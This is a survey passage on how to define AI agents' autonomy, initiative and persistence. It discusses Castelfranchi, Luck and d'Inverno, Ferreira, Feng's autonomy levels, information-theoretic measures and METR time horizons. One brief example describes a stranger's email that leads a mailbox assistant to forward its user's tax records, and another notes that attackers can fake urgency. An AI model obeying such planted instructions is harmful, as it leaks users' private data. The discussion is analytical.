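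Used as a definition of agency, the test makes whether a system is an agent depend on what observers know about it. Shoham observes that children of about four to six say that clouds move because they follow us, and that people drop such explanations as they learn more. Similarly, if researchers found a short mechanical account of how a model ranks emails, the assistant would stop being an agent even though its behavior hadn't changed. The test also doesn't detect initiative. A chatbot that acts only when someone types a question could pass, because the simplest explanation of its answer may well be that it took "Paris" to mean the town in Texas.

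### Autonomous from whom?

Castelfranchi argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation. Castelfranchi's later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), give the full form: *X* is autonomous from *Y*, in context *C*, with respect to goal *G*. The same *X* may have no autonomy from *Z*, or from *Y* in a different context.

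*Y* can be the environment. An agent is autonomous from a stimulus if its response depends on what the stimulus means for its goal. The agent acts if the goal is unsatisfied and otherwise does nothing. *Y* can also be another agent. In that case, Castelfranchi distinguishes *executive* autonomy, roughly freedom in how to carry out a goal, from *motivational* autonomy, which requires goals of one's own.

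Mirsky uses a guide dog as a model for AI teammates. If its handler tells it to cross a road when a car is coming, the dog refuses. It is autonomous from its handler in that decision, but its refusal serves a goal that others gave it, because people trained it to keep its handler safe.

For software, the choice of *Y* can determine whether an agent counts as autonomous. Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the mailbox assistant to forward its user's tax records, and it does so while the user is asleep. The assistant acted with complete autonomy from its user but none from the stranger. Castelfranchi proposed a "double filter" against such influence, which would give the agent control of both its beliefs and its goals. The agent would believe a message only if it was relevant and credible, and promises and threats could not change its beliefs, though they could change its actions.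 It would adopt someone else's goal only if doing so served a goal it already had.

Few users would want an assistant that fully met the second filter, since it would help only when helping suited its own goals. But the general point seems right, so "acts on its own initiative" is incomplete until someone specifies whose requests count. A user normally wants to know whether the alert was their own idea, while someone investigating a data leak has to consider everyone who could write to the inbox.

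### Goals of its own

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, explicitly rejected this relational view. They took autonomy to be absolute, so that a system either has it or doesn't, whatever the context. Their framework has three tiers:

- An *object* has a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes, which are features that something could perceive.
- An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to achieve in the environment.
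- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one *motivation*, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

Greed, for example, is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce. The tiers also differ in how an agent selects its actions. An ordinary agent's next actions are a function *f*(*G*, *V*, *E*) of its goals *G*, what it perceives *V* and the environment *E*. An autonomous agent's next actions also depend on its motivations *M*, so they are a function *g*(*M*, *G*, *V*, *E*).

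The middle tier is very broad. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's goal, and it goes back to being an object when nobody has a use for it. A rock is an agent while a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. Such agents get their goals from other agents, which may in turn have gotten theirs from others. Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations to stop this regress, since something has to generate goals in the first place.

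Luck and d'Inverno's account allows a system built for a purpose to be autonomous, even if its goals ultimately come from its builder, as long as the builder installs motivations and leaves the particular goals to the system. Their own example is a robot on a car production line with three motivations: *achievement* (fixing tires onto cars), *hunger* (keeping up its power) and *self-preservation* (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals of attaching tires, but it may generate the goal of recharging when its power runs low, and it can generate the goal of pausing when it is about to overheat. Although its main motivation is the job it was built to do, they count it as autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. Ordinary programs are not autonomous on this account because they have no motivations from which to generate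 goals.

A robot's motivations can arguably be its own even if a designer gave them to it. People didn't choose their hunger either, and Castelfranchi lists both evolution and design as sources of built-in goals. The comparison isn't perfect, because a designer has purposes that the robot serves and evolution has none. Still, if a motivation must have no outside source to be one's own, it is hard to see who would have any.

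A more serious problem is that the account may now count too many things as autonomous. A motivation, unlike a goal, is not supposed to be a describable state of the environment, but the robot's "hunger" amounts to maintaining its power level, which is easy to describe. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery runs low would seem to be autonomous for the same reason. So would the mailbox assistant, whose checklist includes looking for anything urgent, which the model must turn into particular aims, such as telling the user about an invoice. The formal framework can't exclude these cases because Luck and d'Inverno left open how motivations generate goals.

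A later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, makes room for both views. It treats independence from others as a matter of degree, which engineers can adjust. It treats the ability to generate one's own goals as absolute, so an agent doesn't lose it by needing help with a particular goal. The chapter sets aside, in a parenthesis, the possibility that goal generation also comes in degrees, but the robot vacuum and a person surely differ in how far they can generate their own goals.

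It seems best not to read "on its own initiative" as requiring an agent to have its own goals. That requirement excludes nearly everything unless it allows motivations from a designer, and then it adds little to initiative. Ferreira likewise classifies agents only by whether anyone holds a mandate over them, not by where their goals came from.

### Whether, when and how to act

Initiative requires some choice about whether to act at all. Ferreira calls this the *activation problem*. Most current agents can work out what to do once they have a task, but the activation problem comes earlier. The agent must decide whether anything should happen now, when it should happen, and in what mode, such as acting, asking, monitoring, deferring, escalating or deliberately holding back.

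Ferreira's example is a personal agent that monitors its user's work, messages and health. Within a short time it receives a critical warning from an important system at work, an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours, and a burst of family messages about a school event. The work warning should come first. The health alert can wait for a pause, and the agent can summarize the school messages later. But if the messages said that one of the user's children was hurt and on the way to the hospital, they would come first, and the work warning could wait or go to a colleague. Each signal's priority depends on what the others are, so the agent has to weigh them together, and it would fail if it noticed all three but interrupted the user for each one.

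Ferreira proposes a mechanism, which in outline works as follows:

1. The agent estimates how strongly the situation calls for each of its standing commitments.
2. From this and other factors, it computes a *readiness* λ for each of these commitments.
3. It sets a single bar ϑ for all of them. Sensitivity, risk, uncertainty and the cost of interrupting raise the bar, while urgency and the harm that inaction could do lower it.
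4. Commitments with λ > ϑ become eligible, and the agent picks the one that the situation calls for most, weighted by priority.
5. It then chooses among the permitted behaviors that serve this commitment. Waiting and doing nothing are always among the options.

To apply this to the example with invented numbers, suppose readiness is 0.9 for work, 0.5 for health and 0.2 for school, and the bar is 0.6. Only the work warning gets through. When the user takes a break, an interruption is less disruptive, so the bar falls to 0.4 and the health alert gets through too. Suppose instead that the child is hurt. Readiness for the family commitment jumps to 0.95, the bar drops to 0.3, and the family commitment takes priority.

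But at 0.3 the health alert is also eligible, and a frightened parent doesn't need a reminder to stretch. Because the bar is the same for every commitment, an emergency in one part of life makes it easier for the other commitments to interrupt. The agent can still choose to wait at step 5, where it again considers how disruptive an interruption would be, but this makes the scheme depend heavily on that final choice. Ferreira also acknowledges that an attacker could lower the bar by making a message look urgent.

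The same framework also defines initiative. For Ferreira, an instruction must come from someone with authority over the agent, tell the agent to act, and call for action now. A standing rule adopted earlier "authorizes but does not command". Behavior is *proactive* if it serves no current instruction and follows from a commitment that met the framework's standard. If a user says "send the report" and the agent also points out a scheduling conflict, sending the report follows the instruction, while the warning is proactive.

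Ferreira generally treats a schedule as activation from outside, but the formal definitions distinguish two uses of a trigger. A thermostat's threshold directly produces the response, so the behavior is merely triggered. A periodic tick that only prompts the agent to evaluate its situation does not determine whether or how it acts, so the resulting behavior can be proactive. OpenClaw's heartbeat appears to be this second kind of trigger. Whether the assistant's alerts count as initiative then depends on whether the model evaluates the situation or just reports any email that matches the checklist.

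An observer could test whether an assistant uses judgment or only reacts to signals by changing the context and keeping the signal the same. If the assistant reports a routine invoice the same way on an ordinary afternoon and during its user's wedding, even though the wedding is on the calendar, it is behaving like a thermostat, responding to the signal and ignoring the context. One such comparison wouldn't be enough, since an agent with good judgment might happen to do the same thing both times.

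Holding back is harder to observe. An agent may stay silent because nothing met its threshold for acting, or because something did and it chose to wait. Ferreira counts only the second as deliberate restraint, and notes that outsiders can tell the two apart only if the system's records show how it evaluated the situation. OpenClaw's fixed acknowledgement doesn't show this, since the assistant could return the same words whether the inbox was empty or it judged that a message could wait until morning.

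### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. Their running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
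|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user does the planning | Direct the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edit the plan, divide the tasks, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for direction along the way | Pause it, comment and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, say, or approval for an important action | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
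| 5 | Observer | Produces the full report and works around any obstacles | Read the logs or use an emergency off-switch |

These levels don't measure initiative. A level 1 agent may offer a search query that nobody asked for, and a level 5 agent may work for days and do only what its user requested. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so their scale applies only once someone has made a request. Mirsky proposes a rival scale from 0 to 5, modeled on the levels of vehicle autonomy, and assumes that every agent above level 0 has a *persistent mission* that outlasts particular instructions. This assumption makes unprompted action easier to describe, but the levels still mostly track how far the agent can decide without a human.

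Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can use only a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Both examples are convincing, and they show that a high benchmark score doesn't determine how much autonomy an agent has.

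However, the proposed method for measuring autonomy still partly depends on capability. In an *assisted evaluation*, an agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its score reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a user becomes gradually more involved until the agent reaches the threshold, and the help it needed determines its level. The agent's design affects the result, since an agent that has to stop for approval will get stuck without a user, but so does its skill. A less capable agent that never consults anyone would fail the first round and could end up with a lower level than its design would suggest. Improving its model could then raise its level even if the developer changed nothing else.

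The distinction matters for the proposed *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could then read it. The developer would have to renew it after changing the agent or its environment.

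Certificates could help someone combine agents from several companies. If every agent is at level 1, they will all wait for instructions, and if every agent is at level 5, they may communicate so little that nobody can steer or audit the system. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that a level is an imperfect guide to risk. A level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to start earning money may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none, especially if its user approves everything without reading it.

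A certificate of this kind could also miss a change in initiative. Suppose a developer adds a heartbeat to a level 3 research agent, so it looks for new questions every night and starts work on the ones it finds interesting. The new prompt would require a renewal. But if the agent still consulted its user about each project as often as before, it could keep its level 3 certificate, even though it now starts projects nobody requested.

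## Measuring autonomy with information theory

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by how much help an agent needs from its user. Other researchers have tried to measure it using only a record of how a system and its environment change, without mentioning users or tasks. Their concept of autonomy is closest to control over one's own internal state, one of the senses distinguished above.

Their measures rest on *mutual information*, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Someone who sees the top of a coin lying on a table also knows what is on the underside, so the top provides one bit about the underside. Tossing a different coin provides none. In symbols,

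*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains of it for someone who knows *Y*. There is also a conditional version, *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), which is how much *Y* adds for someone who already knows *Z*.

Let *S* be the current state of a system, *E* the current state of its environment and *S*′ the system's next state. The two measures are

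- *A*\* = *I*(*S*′; *S*), or how well the system's present state predicts its next one, and
- *A* = *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*), or how much the system's present state adds to the prediction for someone who already knows the environment.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed both. (Their version of *A* uses the environment's whole history, but the current state is enough for the examples below.) They recommend *A* when the system cannot influence its environment, and *A*\* when the system fully controls it, because *A* would then count regularities that the system created as the environment's own. Most interesting systems are somewhere in between, where the correlations alone are not enough to tell whether the system or the environment caused them.

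In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) used the same measures to look for biological individuals, which they take to be aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They add a third quantity, *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*), which is the information the environment adds about the system's next state when its current state is already known. If it is zero, the system is *informationally closed*.

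A simple identity connects these quantities. By the chain rule, two clues together provide what one of them provides alone plus what the other then adds, and the order doesn't matter. So

*I*(*S*′; *S*, *E*) = *I*(*S*′; *S*) + *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*)

*I*(*S*′; *S*, *E*) = *I*(*S*′; *E*) + *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*).

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal:

*A*\* + *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*) = *A* + *I*(*S*′; *E*).

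Both sides divide up the same total, but they differ on whether to attribute to the system or to the environment whatever could be predicted from either one alone.

### Four systems with one bit each

In each of these examples, the system and the environment each have two possible states, 0 and 1, and an observer initially has no idea which state either is in. In a random environment, a new fair coin toss determines the environment's state at every step.

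| System | *A*\* | *I*(*S*′; *E* given *S*) | *A* | *I*(*S*′; *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips its state, beside an independent environment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies a random environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the XOR of its state and a random environment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is one of two synchronized clocks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the first two numbers add up to the same total as the last two, as the identity requires.

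The system that flips its state is a very simple clock. Its present state determines its next one, and knowing the environment makes no difference, so it scores the full bit on both measures. The copier scores zero on both because its next state depends entirely on a coin it doesn't control. So far, these scores match the common-sense idea of independence.

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A lamp with a single push button works this way, if *S* is whether the lamp is on and *E* is whether someone presses the button. Suppose someone presses it at random half the time. Knowing only whether the lamp is on doesn't help predict whether it will be on next, and neither does knowing only whether someone is pressing the button, but knowing both is enough to predict it with certainty. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in an earlier version of their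 paper, call such cases complementary or synergistic. *A* has its maximum value for the lamp, even though anyone who can see the lamp and reach the button can turn it on or off at will. A system can therefore have a high value of *A* while someone else controls it completely.

In the last example, the environment is also a clock, and the two always show the same state. Each clock's state perfectly predicts its own future, so *A*\* is 1. But someone who can see the environment's clock learns nothing more from the system's clock, so *A* is 0. The clocks might run on separate batteries, or one might copy a signal from the other, and the record would look the same either way. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, informational closure requires only that the system's own state already predicts whatever influence the environment has, not that the system is causally independent. Stopping one clock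 to see whether the other continues could help distinguish these cases. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of their measure for cases where the observer knows how the system and environment interact, but they concede that synergy remains a problem even then, because neither side alone causes the result.

The four systems also correspond to four kinds of information that Krakauer and colleagues distinguish. Information about the system's next state can be unique to the system (the clock on its own), unique to the environment (the copier), available only from the two together (the lamp) or available from either (the synchronized clocks). Both *A*\* and *A* include the information unique to the system, but *A*\* adds what is available from either source, while *A* adds what is available only from the two together. Real systems mix all four kinds, and researchers still disagree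 about how to calculate the amount of each.

The most important result for defining agents is that a clock gets full marks on both measures, although it perceives nothing, chooses nothing and pursues no goal. The measures therefore capture independence but not agency. A clock with twelve positions would score log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits, more than three times the score of a clock with two. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report on the same work, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. This fits the clock's high scores, since a clock needs only a memory of its previous position.

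The mailbox assistant, by contrast, is useful only because new mail changes what it does. If it ignored the inbox and sent the same alert every hour, its behavior would be easier to predict from its own state, so its score would rise relative to the maximum. A system that chose each action by an internal coin toss would score zero, even though nothing outside influenced it.

The measures also cannot find a system's boundary. Krakauer and colleagues show that moving part of the environment into the system never lowers *A*\* or *A*, so the mailbox assistant together with a kitchen clock would score at least as high as the assistant alone. They say that precise boundaries would require some penalty for size. Even with a penalty, the search could be long. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and an environment. For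 20 variables, that is more than a million.

### Information that a system needs to keep existing

One way to exclude clocks is to ask what the information is for. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, count only the information about its environment that a system needs in order to keep existing, which they call *semantic information*. Their method is roughly as follows:

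1. Choose a boundary between system and environment, a period of time and a probability distribution over the states in which they start.
2. Choose a *viability function*, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium.
3. Scramble the correlations between the system and its environment at the start, let both run and see whether viability at the end has changed.
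4. Find the most thorough scrambling that leaves viability unchanged. The information that survives it is the semantic information.

They illustrate the idea with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields will not make them crumble any faster over the next year. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean will be in much the same condition an hour later as if it had not been moved. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter, and remembers where, is more likely to die if someone moves it to a strange forest.

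In one worked model, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle knowing where the food is. This knowledge is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. Only about 1.37 bits, or about 60% of what it knows, affect whether it survives. Information can also have negative value, as it would for a bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it.

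Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. By this measure, neither the independent clock nor the synchronized clocks are autonomous agents, because the independent clock has no information about its environment, and the synchronized clocks remain just as viable when the relation between them is scrambled. *Hybrid Life*, a survey of artificial life research by Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), describes the proposal as adding causal necessity to measures like those of Krakauer and colleagues.

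It is less clear that the proposal gives the right answer for software. If someone scrambled everything the mailbox assistant knew about the inbox, it would send useless alerts but keep running. So over a day, its information about the inbox has hardly any semantic value. Over a year it might have a lot, because a disappointed user would uninstall the assistant. An agent that had to earn its own hosting fees would score higher on this measure, but requiring this of every agent seems strange, because owners keep most software running, however much initiative it shows.

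Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that much depends on the analyst's choices, including the choice of viability function. Low entropy does not guarantee that the same thing still exists, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They propose detecting agents automatically by searching for the boundaries, time periods and starting distributions that maximize semantic information, but leave this for future work.

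### Agents as patterns in space and time

All of these measures assume that the system is a fixed list of variables. Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), argues that this is too restrictive. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally. The glider can't be defined as a fixed list of cells, because it occupies different cells at different times, and with a different starting arrangement it might have been elsewhere or not have existed.

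Biehl therefore looks for *entities* among patterns that extend through both space and time, and requires every part of an entity to make every other part more probable. A pattern qualifies if its probability is greater than the product of its parts' probabilities, however it is divided into parts. For example, the flipping clock shows 0 and then 1 with probability 1/2. Each of those states alone also has probability 1/2, so their product is 1/4 and the sequence qualifies. Any particular sequence of two coin tosses has probability 1/4, which equals the product, so it does not qualify.

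Biehl acknowledges that soap bubbles also pass this test, so a definition of agents needs further conditions. Under Biehl's definition, an entity acts if its surroundings don't determine what it will do next. More exactly, there must be another possible entity that could exist in the same surroundings and would be different at the next step. Perception depends on which differences in the surroundings affect what the entity becomes. The flipping clock seems to act by this definition, since you can't tell from its surroundings whether 0 or 1 comes next. Requiring agents to have goals would presumably exclude the clock, but Biehl doesn't define goals.

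The idea suits software quite well, because an assistant can move from a laptop to a server and, like the glider, change what it is made of (whether it is then the same agent is a separate problem). But Biehl's calculations cover only systems of two variables over three time steps, and the method isn't feasible for large systems without considerable approximation.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

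Each of these methods requires someone to choose a boundary, a period or a set of states first. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no account of agency can avoid such choices. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behavior to pursue them. They argue that whether a system has each of these four properties depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

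Where we draw an agent's boundary can change important facts about the agent, including which policy is best for it. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Whether we count the stick as part of the person depends on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a program that learns from rewards could enclose its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers.

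**Source of action.** A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not. A causal model can make this distinction precise, but the answer then depends on the variables in the model. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work on discovering agents in such models, and claim that sometimes one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't.

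**Goals.** We could describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C as having the goal of setting it to 20°C. More generally, if every outcome is worth zero, every behavior is optimal, so behavior alone can never show that a system has any particular goal. Researchers who infer goals from behavior have to add a principle for choosing among goals, such as a preference for simple ones.

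**Adaptation.** Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behavior count. A fixed rule that assigns an action to every input could be called adaptive because it responds differently to different inputs, or non-adaptive because it always responds the same way to the same input.

The case about boundaries seems the weakest of the four. The weight of a house also depends on whether we include the furniture, but that only means we must say what we are weighing. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The case about goals is much stronger, and Shoham's cooperative light switch raises the same problem for anyone trying to infer goals from behavior.

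The argument establishes that some commitment is necessary, but it doesn't follow that the choice is arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues claim. Someone who wants to predict a thermostat has a good reason to attribute to it the goal of regulating temperature and no reason to attribute to it the goal of convincing everyone that it is a thermostat. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between frames but leave the question open, and they offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. Speed in physics is also relative to a frame, but there are exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for agency.

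### Whether a stated frame is enough

Perhaps anyone who measures an agent's autonomy should state what they count as the agent and what they count as its environment. Researchers already do this in biology. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach of Krakauer and colleagues to groups of species. It defines the system as the populations of the chosen species and the environment as the total population of all the others. It distinguishes this from the natural environment, which includes physical conditions that the study doesn't model. With these definitions, another team could repeat the calculation and dispute the result without first arguing about what an individual is.

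The mailbox assistant is a harder case because *A* depends on where we draw the system's boundary. We can represent the assistant as one bit, awake or asleep, and its timer as another. The timer alternates and the assistant follows, so the two behave like the synchronized clocks. If the timer is part of the environment, *A* is 0. If the timer is inside the system and only an unrelated inbox is outside, *A* is 1, even though the software is the same. Ferreira generally treats a schedule as activation from outside, which in effect places the timer in the environment. People who consider the timer a feature of the assistant place it inside the system.

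Stating the frame helps by showing what they disagree about, but deciding who is right also requires knowing the purpose of the measurement. If a user wants to know whether an alert was their own idea, the timer belongs inside, because what matters is whether the *user* prompted the alert. If an engineer wants to know what the model contributes, the timer belongs outside. A frame stated without a purpose is therefore incomplete, and a developer who could choose the frame after seeing the results could get almost any score. It would be better to fix the frame in advance and report whether other reasonable frames would change the verdict.

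Estimating how each of an assistant's states affects the next is also impractical. A memory file of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states, and an assistant that wakes every half hour does so only 17,520 times a year, so no log could be long enough. An analyst has to group states, for example into "sent an alert" and "stayed silent". *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) offers a more practical measure, which tests whether a variable's own past helps predict its future beyond what the past of outside variables predicts. But someone still has to choose the variables, and a coarse choice can hide what matters. For example, a record of when alerts were sent doesn't show whether an assistant that sends one a day picks the most urgent message or the first one in the list.

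Even with an ideal frame, *A* and *A*\* wouldn't test for initiative, which requires a system to take account of its situation and still influence whether it acts. The copier lacks initiative because its situation fully determines what it does. The clock lacks it because it doesn't respond to its situation at all, yet it gets a perfect score in any frame that separates it from an independent environment. The measures could support a claim that a system runs without outside influence, but testing for initiative still requires comparisons like the one between an ordinary afternoon and a wedding.

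## Acting over time

A program could act on its own initiative once and never run again. The definition also requires action over time, but that phrase is vague. It might cover both a web server that runs for ten years and a chatbot in a ten-minute conversation.

The phrase appears in the definition that Franklin and Graesser settled on in 1996. For them, an autonomous agent is a system that

1. is "situated within and a part of an environment",
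2. "senses that environment and acts on it",
3. does this "over time",
4. acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", and
5. acts so as to affect "what it senses in the future".

Because an agent must be in an environment, a system can be an agent in one place and not in another. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is an agent in a lit room but not in a dark one. The system must also sense and act for itself, so nobody else should have to feed it input or interpret its output. Its "own agenda" can consist of goals that a designer built into the software, so the definition doesn't require anything like Luck and d'Inverno's motivations.

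Apple's 1994 KidSim definition required persistence before Franklin and Graesser did, using it to exclude subroutines. They considered it a new and important addition. The KidSim definition explains persistence partly in terms of agents having their own agendas, which conflates two ideas, since a program can keep running without an agenda. Franklin and Graesser sensibly gave each idea its own clause.

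### A payroll program and a thermostat

Franklin and Graesser exclude an ordinary payroll program for two reasons. It runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again, so it doesn't act over time. Its output also doesn't normally affect what it senses later. They exclude a typical spell checker on the same grounds, but say one that watched a person type and corrected mistakes on the fly might well be an agent. Each correction would change the text the checker read next.

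The requirement about future sensing needs care, because almost any output can affect later input. If a payroll program underpays someone, that person may complain, and next month's figures will include a correction. Many payroll programs also keep a running total of each employee's pay for the year, so the November run writes a number that the December run reads. The words "so as to" probably help here, because a thermostat is designed to turn on the heating so that its sensor will show a higher temperature, whereas nobody designs a payroll program to pay people *in order to* change next month's input.

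Franklin and Graesser have to accept a thermostat as an agent under their definition, because it senses the temperature, acts on it for years, pursues a goal that someone gave it and changes what it will sense next. They place the thermostat at the low end of a range that has humans at the high end, and remark that any definition risks strange results at the extremes. They concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful, and suggest adding requirements, such as learning, to pick out more useful subclasses.

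That answer is reasonable, but it fits badly with their claim that every agent is goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A basic thermostat only responds to its environment, so either it is not an agent or some agents are not goal-oriented in this sense.

The problem is less serious for the definition examined here, which excludes thermostats without relying on "over time". A thermostat has no AI component, so it doesn't qualify however long it runs.

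Franklin and Graesser also say that every agent has temporal continuity, which they explain as being "a continuously running process". This is much stricter than acting "over time". It seems to exclude a scheduled assistant whose model runs for a few seconds and then stops, so we need to know what kind of persistence an agent must have.

### Four kinds of persistence

People who say that an agent persists could mean any of these:

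- *Run length* is how long the system keeps operating without stopping.
- *Task length* is how large a task the system can complete, which researchers usually measure by how long a skilled person would need for it.
- *Goal pursuit* means continuing toward a goal when something gets in the way, for example by looking for another source when a website is down.
- *Kept state* is whatever the system stores in one run and uses in a later one, such as a file of notes.

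A system can run for a long time, complete long tasks, persist through errors, or keep state without doing the others. A web server may run for years without completing any long task. A model that takes ten minutes to prove a theorem that would take a mathematician a week scores highly on task length, but its run is short. An agent might try five ways around an error within a minute and then keep no record of the run. A spreadsheet can keep its state for decades without pursuing any goal.

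One of Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions for comparing agents is *temporal coherence*, a system's ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent. This seems to measure how well a system persists rather than whether it persists at all. For example, an assistant with two contradictory notes about the same invoice has kept state but isn't very coherent.

### Eighteen hours in ninety days

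Does an agent act over time if it is inactive for most of that time? Suppose an agent starts once an hour, runs for 30 seconds and stops, and does this for 90 days. It runs 2,160 times, for a total of 18 hours, and is inactive for more than 99% of the period.

Neither the length nor the frequency of a system's runs determines whether it acts over time. A payroll program that runs once a month for six hours runs for 18 hours in 90 days, the same total as the agent. Each of its runs is 720 times as long as one of the agent's, but the program only calculates pay, and it would still do only that if it ran every hour.

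Suppose an agent's user wants a deposit back from a former landlord. On Monday at noon, the agent emails the landlord and writes in its notes that it should send a reminder if no answer arrives within three days. At each of the next 71 hourly wakings, it finds no answer and does nothing. At the 72nd, on Thursday at noon, it sends the reminder. The landlord then writes back to ask for the user's bank details, and the agent asks the user whether it may send them.

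Explaining this behavior requires looking at more than one waking, because the reminder depends on a note from three days earlier and the landlord's question would not have arrived without the agent's own emails. The note is a stored *commitment*, a record of something still to be done and when to do it. The payroll program also stores running totals, but they only record what has already happened. The agent also uses its emails to shape its later inputs, as Franklin and Graesser's last clause requires.

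Erasing the stored notes after every waking is one way to check whether they matter. Without them, the agent might never send a reminder, or it might introduce itself to the landlord every hour. But it might also do fairly well if it checked its sent mail, found its first email and worked out from the date that a reminder was due. The sent mail would then replace the notes as its record. So a test for persistence has to account for what an agent leaves in its surroundings as well as what it keeps in its own files.

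A payroll program that keeps a list of failed payments and retries them every Friday would also have commitments of this kind, so it would act over time to a small extent. This seems acceptable, since the program still has no AI component.

The gaps between hourly runs aren't enough to show that the system is 2,160 short-lived agents, each leaving notes for the next, rather than one agent acting over 90 days. In one setup, the harness runs continuously and counts down to the next run of the model. In another, the computer's scheduler starts the whole program afresh every hour, and no part of it runs in between. The landlord would get the same emails at the same times in either case, so if conduct is what makes something an agent, this difference shouldn't matter. Whether the system is one agent or many is a question about identity, which also comes up when an owner replaces the model.

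"Over time" seems best read as requiring that a system's earlier actions or decisions affect what it does later, either through its stored state or through its surroundings. This reading sets no minimum duration, so a coding agent that runs a test, reads the error and edits the file within two minutes qualifies. Anyone who needs a longer period, such as a researcher studying agents that run for months, can specify one.

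### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known figures about AI and time come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached *time horizons* of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

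It would be natural to conclude that agents can now work alone for 27 hours, but that isn't what the figure means. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects this reading. A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, with difficulty expressed in human working time. The standard method is as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes an average of the successful attempts' times. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
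2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is 1/2. If *b* were 1, to take an invented value, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance on tasks of 27/4 = 6.75 hours.

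The horizon is an average over very different kinds of tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

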